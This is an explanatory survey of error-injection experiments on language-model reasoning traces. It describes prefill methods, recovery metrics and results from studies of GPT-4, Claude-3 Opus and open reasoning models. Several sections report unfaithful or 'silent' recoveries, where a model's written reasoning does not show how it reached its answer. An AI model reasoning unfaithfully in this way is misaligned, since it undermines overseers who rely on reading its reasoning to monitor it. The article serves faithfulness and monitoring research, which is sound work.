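# Injecting errors into AI reasoning traces and measuring recovery

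## How is an error injected into a model's reasoning, and how is recovery measured?

Error injection is a method for studying how large language models reason in writing. A researcher takes a step-by-step solution, introduces an error into one step, and has a model continue from there. The final answer shows whether the error made a difference, and the text between the error and the answer sometimes shows how. The method goes back to two 2023 papers, Gao's *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought* and *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, which examined how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning.

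Some developers hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning, which works only if the reasoning affects what the models then do. Models also receive wrong steps from outside, and Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, list tool outputs, retrieved documents and other models' reasoning as sources. Natural mistakes are hard to study. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for cases in which a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, but they found few, and labelling every step of every solution would have been impractical. When experimenters inject an error, they know in advance where it is and what the right value would have been.

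### Chain of thought, reasoning models and prefilling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. The step-by-step text it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought, and a reasoning trace is one such chain of thought, written for a particular problem. At first, users had to ask for this text with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, including early examples such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write it without being asked and at much greater length. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some test such as a right answer, or by having them imitate the output of a model trained that way. A reasoning model's output consists of a thinking phase, enclosed in special markers, and an answer for the user.

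In prefilling, the experimenter writes the first part of the model's output after the user's question, and the model generates the rest, called the continuation, as if it had written the first part itself. The model computes each token from the preceding text and has no separate record of who wrote it. A planted sentence is therefore processed in the same way as one of the model's own, though its style or content may still be unusual enough to affect what follows.

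Commercial services restrict prefilling. Anthropic offered it only with extended thinking (its name for long reasoning before the answer) switched off, according to its documentation page *Prefill Claude's response*. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it at all, according to Agno's user notice *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Experiments that alter the thinking phase itself therefore run mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

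### One wrong step and three outcomes

An experimenter might ask a model how many rolls a baker has left after filling 3 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 9. The model's trace might read, "3 trays of 12 rolls make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. The baker sold 9, so 36 − 9 = 27 remain." To inject an error, the experimenter changes 36 to 38 in the first sentence, deletes the second sentence, and has the model continue from "3 × 12 = 38 rolls."

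| Outcome | A possible continuation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | "The baker sold 9, so 38 − 9 = 29 remain." | 29 |
| Explicit repair | "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36, not 38. The baker sold 9, so 36 − 9 = 27 remain." | 27 |
| Silent recovery | "The baker sold 9, so 27 remain." | 27 |

In the last row, the 38 remains in the text with no acknowledgment that it is an error, and no subtraction leads from it to 27. Papers also call this outcome bypass, unfaithful recovery or hidden self-correction.

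Some continuations do not fit the table. A model might answer 26 because it made its own mistake in the subtraction, so the answer is wrong even though the injected error did not spread. Jia and Mu class every wrong answer as propagation, but concede that the cause can be ambiguous in borderline cases. As a check, they counted how often words and numbers found only in the planted step reappeared in the continuation, and found more of them in continuations with wrong answers than in silent recoveries. In the bakery problem, the equivalent check is whether the wrong answer is 29.

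### The procedure

The experiment begins with reasoning traces that end in the right answer. If the model could not already solve the bakery problem, we couldn't tell whether the 38 caused a wrong answer after the injection. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4, Claude-3 Opus and Llama-3 70B on four sets of arithmetic word problems, manually removed traces with wrong answers or invalid reasoning, and sampled 300 traces for each model and problem set. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used a stricter filter, keeping only problems that all their models had solved, including 600 in mathematics. They also allowed at most 20 problems with the same answer, because a model that guesses common numbers would otherwise appear to recover.

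This filter probably makes recovery rates higher than they would be on problems near a model's limit. The smallest model in that study has 1.5 billion parameters, so the problems that pass the filter are easy for models twenty times its size. A model that solves a problem easily can probably solve it again after a bad step.

Next the experimenter picks a step. Some pick a particular number and others a position in the trace. Von Recum's group split each trace at its blank lines into steps $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and defined the position of step $i$ as the share of the characters written by its end:

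$$t_i = \frac{|R_1| + \dots + |R_i|}{|R_1| + \dots + |R_n|}$$

In a trace with steps of 100, 300, 400 and 200 characters, the steps have positions 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The researchers targeted positions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and chose the step nearest to each.

The injected error has to change the final answer if the model follows it. In the bakery trace, following the planted 38 leads to 29, so a final answer of 27 shows that the model departed from the planted text. If the trace also mentioned that the bakery opens at 7 o'clock and the experimenter changed the 7 to an 8, the model could accept the error and still answer 27. The experiment would then wrongly record a recovery. For this reason, Yee's team checked every altered number by hand and discarded changes to step numbers and to numbers in names, such as "horse #7".

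Multiple-choice questions can create the same illusion. Lanham and colleagues noticed that when a chain of thought ends in a value that isn't among the options, the model often chooses the nearest one. If the bakery question offered 17, 27 and 37, a model that had followed the error to 29 might well choose 27.

Some researchers create the wrong step with a fixed rule. Yee's team found numbers by pattern matching and, in their basic version, shifted them up or down by a random whole number of at most 3. In arithmetic problems, Jia and Mu changed a number or swapped an operator, such as plus for minus. For questions without arithmetic, they used five verbal changes, including confidently asserting a wrong option and denying a stated fact. Other researchers have a language model write the wrong step. Lanham and colleagues did this and judged that at least 80% of the resulting steps contained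 a plausible mistake. A step with no real mistake inflates apparent recovery because it doesn't disturb the right answer.

The experimenter then deletes everything after the corrupted step. If the sentence "36 − 9 = 27" had remained in the bakery trace, the model could have copied the answer. The experimenter gives the model the question and the shortened trace, and the model continues the trace from there.

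Experimenters measure recovery by comparing the model's final answer with the known correct one. Yee's team appended a second prompt that asked for the answer in numerals, extracted the first number from the reply, and compared it with the target. A careful experiment also includes a control, in which the model continues from the original trace, cut at the same point but with no error inserted. Some of these continuations also reach wrong answers, because models usually choose their words partly at random and because the interruption itself can cause mistakes. Without the control, the experimenter would blame those failures on the injected error.

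### Design choices that move the result

Experiments that follow this outline differ in whose reasoning they corrupt. Text is on-policy for a model if the model would itself be likely to write it, and off-policy otherwise. In a model's own trace, the steps before the planted error are on-policy, but the error itself usually is not. Von Recum's group used each model's own traces. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead took wrong reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they did not otherwise test. They sampled five attempts at each question, kept a wrong one, and dropped the question if all five were right, so their sample leans towards questions that a small model gets wrong.

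Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, corrupted the solutions that come with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and had 13 models complete them. In one published completion, Google's Gemini 3 Flash noted that "the partial solution had a typo". The wording suggests that the model treated the planted step as somebody else's work, and correcting another person's typo may be easier for a model than abandoning reasoning that it continues as its own.

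Von Recum and colleagues tested whether it matters which model began a trace. They cut traces 30% of the way through, applied an intervention, and let a different model finish. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, reached the right answer in most attempts on 97% to 99% of problems, whichever of three models had begun the trace. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on 65% to 68%. In this setting, the ability of the model that finished the trace mattered far more than which model had begun it. However, all three models that began the traces were reasoning models, and the traces were sound up to the altered step, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is given another model's complete wrong solution.

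Yang and colleagues put an entire wrong solution, often including its final answer, at the start of the thinking phase, and the model could then continue thinking. In the bakery example, the trace would start with 38, go on to 29 and give 29 as the result before the model had written anything. Phan and colleagues also injected at the start, but only a short arithmetic error, which they had GPT-5 write for each question. Another approach is to alter a single step later in the reasoning. Von Recum's group found that earlier interventions did more damage to the final answer, probably because fewer correct steps precede them. The group also criticised injection at the start as unrealistic and closer to an attack on the prompt, because none of the text comes from the model's own reasoning.

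The experimenter also chooses how the model gives its answer. In a forced continuation, the model resumes its output directly after the error. In a fresh turn, the experimenter shows the model the question and the whole corrupted trace, then asks for the answer in a new message. Jia and Mu reject the fresh turn because the model can ignore the trace and solve the problem again from the question. Their own method makes this less likely but still possible, because the model can still see the question during a forced continuation and can compute 3 × 12 − 9 again. On GSM8K, only 3.9% of the continuations by their main model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, ended in a wrong answer.

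Reasoning models write their answer after the thinking phase closes, which gives them something like a fresh turn. Phan and colleagues scored the two parts separately. On GSM8K problems with an injected error, three DeepSeek-R1 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the thinking phase still contained the error and its consequences. In the bakery example, the thinking would conclude with 29 and the answer would give 27. Such cases count as propagation if the experimenter scores the thinking, but as recoveries if the experimenter scores the answer.

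Researchers also differ in how many continuations they draw. Yee's team set the models to always pick the most likely token, which gives one continuation per trace and a yes-or-no result. Drawing several at random gives a success rate for each trace. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) studies a model's own failed attempts at competition mathematics. The researchers cut each failed trace at ten evenly spaced points and drew 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces they show, the success rate was high at the early cuts, fell sharply, and then stayed low. A single continuation per cut would have shown this pattern only roughly.

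### Counting recoveries

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 problems like the bakery one. The model gets 190 right from the clean control and 120 right after the injection. Three common measures can be calculated from these figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recovery rate | 120 ÷ 200 | 60% |
| Ratio to the clean control | 120 ÷ 190 | 63% |
| Accuracy drop | 95% − 60% | 35 points |

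The raw rate attributes every failure to the injected error, including failures on problems that the model would have missed anyway. The ratio corrects for this by measuring the share of clean accuracy that remains, but only in aggregate, because the 120 successes may include problems that the control missed. If 4 of them come from the 10 that the control missed, then the model still solved 116 of the 190 that the control got right, or 61%.

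Aravindan and Kejriwal report both the ratio and the drop, and models with similar drops can have quite different ratios. After an arithmetic error, Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%. The drops are nearly equal, at 56 and 58 points, but the ratios are 0.41 and 0.28, so by this measure Ministral kept a much smaller share of its accuracy. Strong models cluster near the top of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% on clean solutions and 99% on corrupted ones, which the table lists as a ratio of 1.000. Each type of error was tested on 100 problems, so a one-point difference is a single problem.

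Studies also differ in what they mean by "clean". Aravindan and Kejriwal's control starts from a correct partial solution, so in the bakery case the model receives the 36 and only has to do the subtraction. Yang and colleagues compared against the model working without intervention, and *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* also includes a success rate from the question alone. A correct partial solution usually makes a problem easier, especially for a weak model, so the same accuracy after injection looks like a larger loss when compared with that control.

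An experimenter who samples several continuations per trace needs a rule for when the trace counts as recovered. Von Recum and colleagues drew eight and mainly reported majority robustness, which requires at least five right answers (in general, $K \geq \lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$, where $K$ of $N$ continuations are right). They also calculated a lenient version (at least one right) and a strict one (all eight). The choice of rule can change the reported recovery rate drastically. If every trace had the same chance of success on each independent attempt, the three criteria would give the following rates.

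| Chance that one continuation is right | At least 1 of 8 | At least 5 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 59% | 2% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99% | 43% |

The majority criterion pushes figures towards 0% or 100%, so a model that fails one attempt in ten looks almost perfect. Von Recum and colleagues prefer it because it is less sensitive to answers that go wrong by chance, which is a sound reason for using it to measure how disruptive an intervention is. But someone who runs the model once and relies on the result needs the single-continuation rate.

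Comparing one attempt with several shows how much the chance of recovery varies between real traces. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026), researchers injected no errors and instead resumed models from points where their own reasoning had gone wrong. For a Qwen3 model, a single continuation recovered at 26.6% of these points, and at least one of four continuations recovered at 35.7%. If every point had the same 26.6% chance of recovery, at least one of four independent continuations would have recovered at about 71% of them. The actual figure is much lower, so recoveries must be concentrated at a minority of points, with little or no chance of recovery at most of the others.

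Accuracy also doesn't show how much extra reasoning a model needs to recover, so von Recum and colleagues measured the change in trace length. Injecting a false mathematical statement lengthened QwQ-32B's traces by about 18% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by about 66%.

All of these measures count right answers, regardless of what the model wrote before reaching them. Suppose that 30 of the 120 recoveries in the example are explicit repairs and 90 are silent, which is 15% and 45% of the 200 problems. A second model with 90 explicit repairs and 30 silent recoveries would have the same raw rate of 60%, the same ratio and the same drop, even though it would have openly corrected the error in three quarters of its recoveries and the first model in only one quarter.

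Yee and colleagues added 1 to a number in GSM8K solutions and found that GPT-4 recovered in 79% of cases and Claude-3 Opus in 68%. Their annotators classed 51% of GPT-4's responses as faithful recoveries, against 3% for Claude-3 Opus. The annotators worked by hand because the team could not build an accurate automatic labeller. Automatic labels remain unreliable for this distinction, as Jia and Mu found when they reworded the instructions to their judging model. Yee and colleagues also counted a recovery as faithful if the response redid the calculation correctly without remarking on the mistake. If a model followed "3 × 12 = 38 rolls" with "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 9 = 27", their annotators would have called the recovery faithful. A stricter definition, which requires the model to state that the step is wrong, would class it as silent.

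## What did the first experiments find, before models were trained to reason at length?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers injected errors into the reasoning of models such as GPT-4 and Claude-3 Opus, which wrote a few sentences of reasoning when a prompt asked for it. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the recovery rates measured then are of only historical interest. Later studies used the same methods and continued to disagree about what it means when a model gets the right answer from wrong reasoning.

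### Changing one number

In an April 2023 post, *Shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, Leo Gao had GPT-4 solve GSM8K problems step by step and kept the traces that ended in the right answer. In each trace, Gao changed a randomly chosen number by at most 3 and had the model continue. GPT-4 still got the right answer in 68% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 33%. A base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, got it right in 63%. With samples of 100, the five-point gap between the two GPT-4 versions could be due to chance.

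One possible reason is that GPT-4 could solve such easy problems without writing out any reasoning. To check, Gao looked only at problems that GPT-4 solved with a chain of thought but got wrong without one. The rate barely changed, at 65%.

Gao also used Shapley values to estimate how much each number in a trace depended on the numbers before it. A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit for a joint result by averaging what each contributor adds to every possible combination of the others. Here the contributors were the earlier numbers, and Gao replaced those left out of a combination with underscores. In the one example analysed, credit was more spread out in more capable models, with an entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.80 for an older OpenAI model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. If a model draws on several earlier mentions of a value, altering one of them changes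 little, which may partly explain why GPT-4 recovered so often.

Gao offered two explanations for the recoveries. The model might treat the altered number as a typo and carry on with the number it expected, or it might do some of its computation without writing it down. The experiment could not distinguish between them, and Gao concluded only that naive optimism about reading models' reasoning was mistaken. The injection method also mixed easy and hard cases, because it could alter any number in the trace, including one that the model had copied from the question and could look up again.

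### Lanham's adding-mistakes test

Later in 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test on more varied questions. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which involve little or no arithmetic. The model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each.

To make a mistake, they gave a second model, which was a base model, three worked examples, the question and one sentence of the reasoning, and asked for a new version of the sentence "with at least one mistake added". It wrote at most 30 tokens per mistake. The first model then continued from the mistaken sentence and chose an option.

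They then counted how often the model chose the same option as before, plotted this against the position of the mistake in the trace, and reported the area above the curve. This area is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions. On AQuA's algebra problems, for example, about half of the answers changed.

| Question set | Content | Adding-mistakes score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
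|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the best ending for a text | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
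| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. A mistake in such reasoning should not change the answer, so they took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not used the reasoning. They also ran a second test, cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer at once, and it ranked the eight sets in almost the same order. A model can use its reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but mistakes in it changed nearly a third of the answers.

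An answer can also stay the same because the model explicitly corrected the error, which the test counts as ignoring the reasoning, or because the model solved the problem again from the question. The score doesn't correct for the opposite problem, answers that changed only because the researchers sampled the continuations at random.

Multiple choice can also hide the effect of a mistake, as in the bakery example. In an AQuA example that Lanham and colleagues published, the mistake changed 24% to 20%, which led the model to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%. Because 6% was not an option, the model chose 4.67%, although the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

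### Do larger models rely less on their reasoning?

Lanham and colleagues' best-known claim is that larger models rely less on what they write. To save computation, they compared model sizes by how often each model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, rather than running the adding-mistakes test on every size. This simpler measure had predicted the test's results well across the eight question sets. The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, answers stayed the same more often with larger models and easier sums. The researchers concluded that developers who need trustworthy explanations may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

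Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment on three families of open models and found similar trends in some of them. They also found a flaw in the measure. A weak model that tends to pick option A, whatever the question, gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so appears to ignore its reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, counted how often the model still chose the same letter, and divided the original figure by this rate:

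$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

After the correction, the pattern became much flatter in the Pythia models, the smallest family, but larger Llama 2 models still changed their answers less than smaller ones. The corrected score also tracked accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.74$, against 0.025 before the correction). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the score measures faithfulness, or how accurately the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

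Arithmetic explains much of the link with accuracy, because a model that answers a question correctly both with and without reasoning gives the same answer both times. Anthropic's largest model scored 96% on ARC Easy both with and without reasoning, so its answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions, regardless of how much it used the reasoning.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared a related score, based on how disturbing the reasoning affects the answer, with human judgements of the same traces. The score separated faithful from unfaithful traces worse than chance (0.349, where 0.5 is chance). Traces that people had labelled both faithful and correct received the lowest faithfulness scores. The suggested reason is that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when some steps are missing. If so, a high recovery rate may be a sign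 of competence and is weak evidence that the written reasoning was unfaithful.

### Yee's three experiments

The early studies counted right answers without looking at how the models reached them, whereas Yee and colleagues (2024) read the models' continuations. They used four sets of word problems: MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K. In each condition, between about 200 and 295 of the 300 traces for each model and problem set passed their checks.

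Three undergraduates divided the responses between them and met weekly to compare their judgements. They sorted each recovery into one of five categories, three faithful and two unfaithful. In the faithful categories, the model points out the mistake, redoes the calculation, or writes the right value directly after the wrong one. In the unfaithful categories, the text after the error either gives no hint of how the model got back to the right value or makes no sense. Some faithful recoveries, like all the unfaithful ones, never mention the mistake. The published tables merge the three faithful categories, so they do not show how often GPT-4 pointed out a mistake.

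The first experiment compared small errors with large ones. The researchers added either 1 or 101 to the same number, so the bakery trace would read "3 × 12 = 37" or "3 × 12 = 137". They expected models to recover more often from the more obvious error, and all three did. The table gives the results for GSM8K.

| Model | Error | All recoveries | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
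| GPT-4 | +101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude-3 Opus | +1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude-3 Opus | +101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama-3 70B | +1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama-3 70B | +101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

Results on the other three problem sets were much the same. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones. Claude-3 Opus made many more unfaithful recoveries, while its few faithful ones stayed level or became rarer. Llama-3 made more of both kinds.

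In the second experiment, Yee's team gave the models reason to expect mistakes. In one version, they replaced ten non-numerical characters before the error with random ones, so that the text looked badly typed. In another, they changed the prompt to "Let's think step by step, being careful to notice and fix any mistakes." The recovery rates on GSM8K were as follows.

| Model | Kind of recovery | Unaltered text | Random characters | Prompt to look for mistakes |
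|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Faithful | 52% | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | Unfaithful | 27% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude-3 Opus | Faithful | 3% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude-3 Opus | Unfaithful | 66% | 97% | 61% |
| Llama-3 70B | Faithful | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | Unfaithful | 41% | 52% | 38% |

The garbled text led Claude-3 Opus to recover in almost every case on all four sets, and the model almost never wrote anything that explained the recovery. This looks like the typo correction that Gao suspected, since a wrong number in a passage with several obvious typing errors is probably another typo. The random characters contained no information about which number was wrong or what the right one was, so the model must have obtained the value from the question, the preceding steps or its own unwritten computation.

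Prompting models to look for mistakes changed what they wrote more than how often they reached the right answer. Claude-3 Opus made about five times as many faithful recoveries, but its overall recovery rate rose by only seven percentage points. Llama-3 wrote more faithful recoveries on every dataset, but its rate of reaching the right answer fell by about six points on both ASDiv and SVAMP.

The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied the evidence for the right value. A copying error changes a number that has already appeared correctly, such as the 12 rolls per tray in the bakery question, so the model can look up the correct number. A calculation error changes a newly computed value, such as the 36, so the model has to compute it again. In a repeated calculation error, the wrong value appears twice, as in "3 × 12 = 38 rolls. The baker starts with 38 rolls", so the text seems to confirm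 the error. Each cell below gives the faithful recoveries first and the unfaithful ones second, as shares of all responses.

| Problem set | Copying error | Calculation error | Repeated calculation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 73% / 27% | 68% / 9% | 25% / 7% |
| ASDiv | 67% / 31% | 51% / 23% | 16% / 36% |
| SVAMP | 68% / 30% | 55% / 21% | 14% / 41% |
| GSM8K | 58% / 37% | 52% / 27% | 13% / 14% |

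On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of the copying errors, 79% of the calculation errors and 26% of the repeated errors. A single recovery rate for GPT-4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of error. Gao's 68%, for instance, is an average over errors in randomly chosen numbers. Part of the drop for repeated errors may reflect different problems and positions, because these errors come from traces that use a value twice and the model resumes at a later point. Later studies examined the type and difficulty of errors much more closely.

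### Are there two mechanisms of recovery?

Yee and colleagues interpreted these figures using a form of argument from psychology and neuroscience. If a brain injury destroys one ability and spares another, the two abilities probably depend on different processes. Similarly, if a change to the text affects faithful and unfaithful recoveries differently, different mechanisms may produce them. The researchers found such differences in most comparisons and inferred that language models have two modes of reasoning, one in which the text supports the conclusion and another in which the model reaches the conclusion by internal processes that the text does not fully capture.

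The rates in their appendix do not fit their summary that whatever increased faithful recoveries decreased unfaithful ones, and the reverse. Larger errors increased both kinds in Llama-3 on all four datasets. In GPT-4, both kinds were less common for calculation errors than for copying errors on all four. GPT-4's faithful recoveries were also less common for repeated calculation errors than for single ones on every dataset, but its unfaithful recoveries were more common on ASDiv and SVAMP and less common on the other two. The effect of larger errors also depended on the model, with unfaithful recoveries becoming rarer in GPT-4 and more common in Claude-3 Opus.

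The argument for separate mechanisms requires only that faithful and unfaithful recoveries respond differently, not that they move in opposite directions. But a single mechanism could also produce different responses. A model might either detect a wrong number or not, and each model might have its own tendency to mention the error or leave it unmentioned. Larger errors are easier to detect, so recoveries would increase in every model. Most of the increase appears as faithful recoveries in GPT-4 and as unfaithful ones in Claude-3 Opus. Llama-3's results on GSM8K fit this explanation almost exactly, since its recovery rate more than doubled while the faithful share of its recoveries stayed at 8% to 9%.

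Explaining GPT-4's results takes one more assumption, that the model comments more readily on more glaring errors, because the faithful share of its recoveries on GSM8K rose from 64% to 83%. This is plausible, and it would also explain the decline in unfaithful recoveries. When 98% of all responses are recoveries and 81% are faithful recoveries, at most 17% can be unfaithful. Yee's team used a multinomial logistic regression, which in effect tests whether the mixture of faithful and unfaithful recoveries has changed. It cannot show whether the change is in how the model recovers or in how it reports the recovery.

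The result also depends somewhat on the labels. When the researchers counted only recoveries with no textual trace as unfaithful and left out those with incoherent text, the conclusions mostly held, but the differences in GPT-4's responses in the second experiment were no longer statistically significant. They did not test the opposite regrouping, in which only an explicit remark about the error would count as faithful. The prompt format may matter too, because the corrupted trace and its completion appear as separate assistant messages, and a model may comment more readily on the previous message when it begins a new one.

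The experiments support a more limited conclusion, that reaching the right answer and writing about the error can change separately. The best evidence is that prompting models to look for mistakes made them more explicit about errors without making them reliably more accurate. Later researchers examined models' internal activations directly to see whether a model that recovers without mentioning the error has registered it.

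### Tracing causes from instruction to answer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used error injection as part of a causal analysis of the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer. Ideally, the instruction would affect the answer only through the chain of thought. To test whether the reasoning influences the answer, they kept the instruction fixed and supplied either a correct solution or a corrupted one, with random digits in the mathematics problems and negated statements in the logic problems. To test whether the instruction influences the answer directly, they kept the reasoning fixed and reworded the instruction or added a hint towards a wrong answer. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and task showed the ideal pattern. In 10 combinations, both the reasoning and the instruction influenced the answer.

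On GSM8K, corrupted numbers cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74% to 2%, while GPT-4's fell only from 95% to 93%. On three-digit multiplication, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 4%. Without any written reasoning, it solved about half of the problems in each set, so a difference in its ability to answer without reasoning cannot explain the contrast. GPT-4 may have recovered on the word problems because the question and the wording of the steps still indicate what to calculate, and each sum is easy to redo. The partial products in a long multiplication are harder to replace.

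Bao and colleagues nevertheless classed both of these cases as the ideal causal chain. They did so for GSM8K because a correct solution raised GPT-4's accuracy significantly, by five points, even though a corrupted one did not lower it significantly. The label therefore gives little indication of how a model will respond to an error. The researchers also set aside corruptions that swapped names or reordered steps, because models usually disregarded the altered text and started a new line of reasoning. Their results thus come from the kinds of corruption that models tend to follow.

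They also report that assistant training weakened the link between reasoning and answer in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They measured this link by the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the reasoning was corrupted. The trained models were less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall as far. On GSM8K, corrupted reasoning lowered the base model's accuracy from 43% to 1% and the fully trained version's from 32% to 1%, so both lost nearly all of their original accuracy.

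### What remained unsettled in 2024

The studies measured very different recovery rates for GPT-4 on the same collection of problems. Gao found 68%, Yee found 79% for small calculation errors, and in Bao's experiments GPT-4 kept about 98% of its original accuracy. The size of the errors probably explains much of the difference, since Bao's random digits often produce numbers that are far off, and Yee and colleagues also measured 98% when they added 101. But the studies also used different versions of GPT-4 and different ways of choosing the number, and nobody had varied these one at a time.

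It was also unclear how closely injected errors resemble the mistakes that models make on their own. Yee's team collected 200 GPT-4 traces with wrong reasoning and had 74 left after removing faulty questions and disputable answers. Seven contained a calculation error that spread through the trace, like the errors the team injected, and six more showed an attempt to skip intermediate steps. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that the kinds of errors and recoveries they studied occur naturally. But about nine in ten of the 74 failures did not involve a spreading calculation error. Misreading a question or choosing the wrong method leaves no single wrong number to correct, so the recovery rates for altered numbers may not apply to such mistakes.

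Finally, the traces were short. Most in the study by Lanham and colleagues had three to six sentences, so a model had only two or three sentences left to correct a mistake in the middle. Its training also had not rewarded it for checking its work over several pages.

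## How often do reasoning models recover from a wrong step?

In a study published in February 2026, von Recum and colleagues altered correct reasoning traces from nine open-weight reasoning models and had each model continue from its own altered trace. When the alteration was a wrong step, eight of the nine models still reached the right answer in more than 94% of attempts on mathematics and logic problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so in 88% of attempts in mathematics and 64% in logic.

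### Seven interventions

The nine models have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. Five of them learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The others are Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The researchers used 231 science problems and 326 logic problems in addition to the 600 mathematics problems.

They applied seven interventions, one at a time, at each of the five positions in the trace.

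| Intervention | Change to the trace |
|---|---|
| Wrong step | Add a plausible but incorrect next step |
| Invented fact | Insert a false mathematical statement that looks helpful |
| Unrelated opening | Replace the step with the start of reasoning about another topic |
| Wikipedia text | Replace the step with an unrelated paragraph |
| Random characters | Insert characters until they make up a third of the step |
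| Another model's step | Add a correct next step that a different model wrote |
| Paraphrase | Reword the whole trace up to that point |

Only two of the seven interventions, the wrong step and the invented fact, inject errors. The other five test how the models handle irrelevant text or a change of style. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the new text for every intervention except the Wikipedia paragraph and the random characters. Each model continued each altered trace eight times, for a total of 280 continuations per model per problem and about 2.9 million in the whole study.

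### Recovery by model

Von Recum's group report majority robustness mainly in a graph and describe it as near-perfect in most cases. For three models that resumed their own traces at the 30% mark, they give exact averages of 65% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 94% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 99% for QwQ-32B.

The study's appendix reports how often a single continuation ended in the right answer, and the table below averages those figures over the five positions. The study has no control in which a model continues from its unaltered trace, so the closest comparison is continuing from a correct step written by another model.

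| Model | Mathematics, correct step | Mathematics, wrong step | Science, correct step | Science, wrong step | Logic, correct step | Logic, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 90.7% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 74.4% | 63.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98.2% | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96.9% | 96.2% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
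| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.4% | 99.3% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99.2% | 98.8% | 91.4% | 91.5% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
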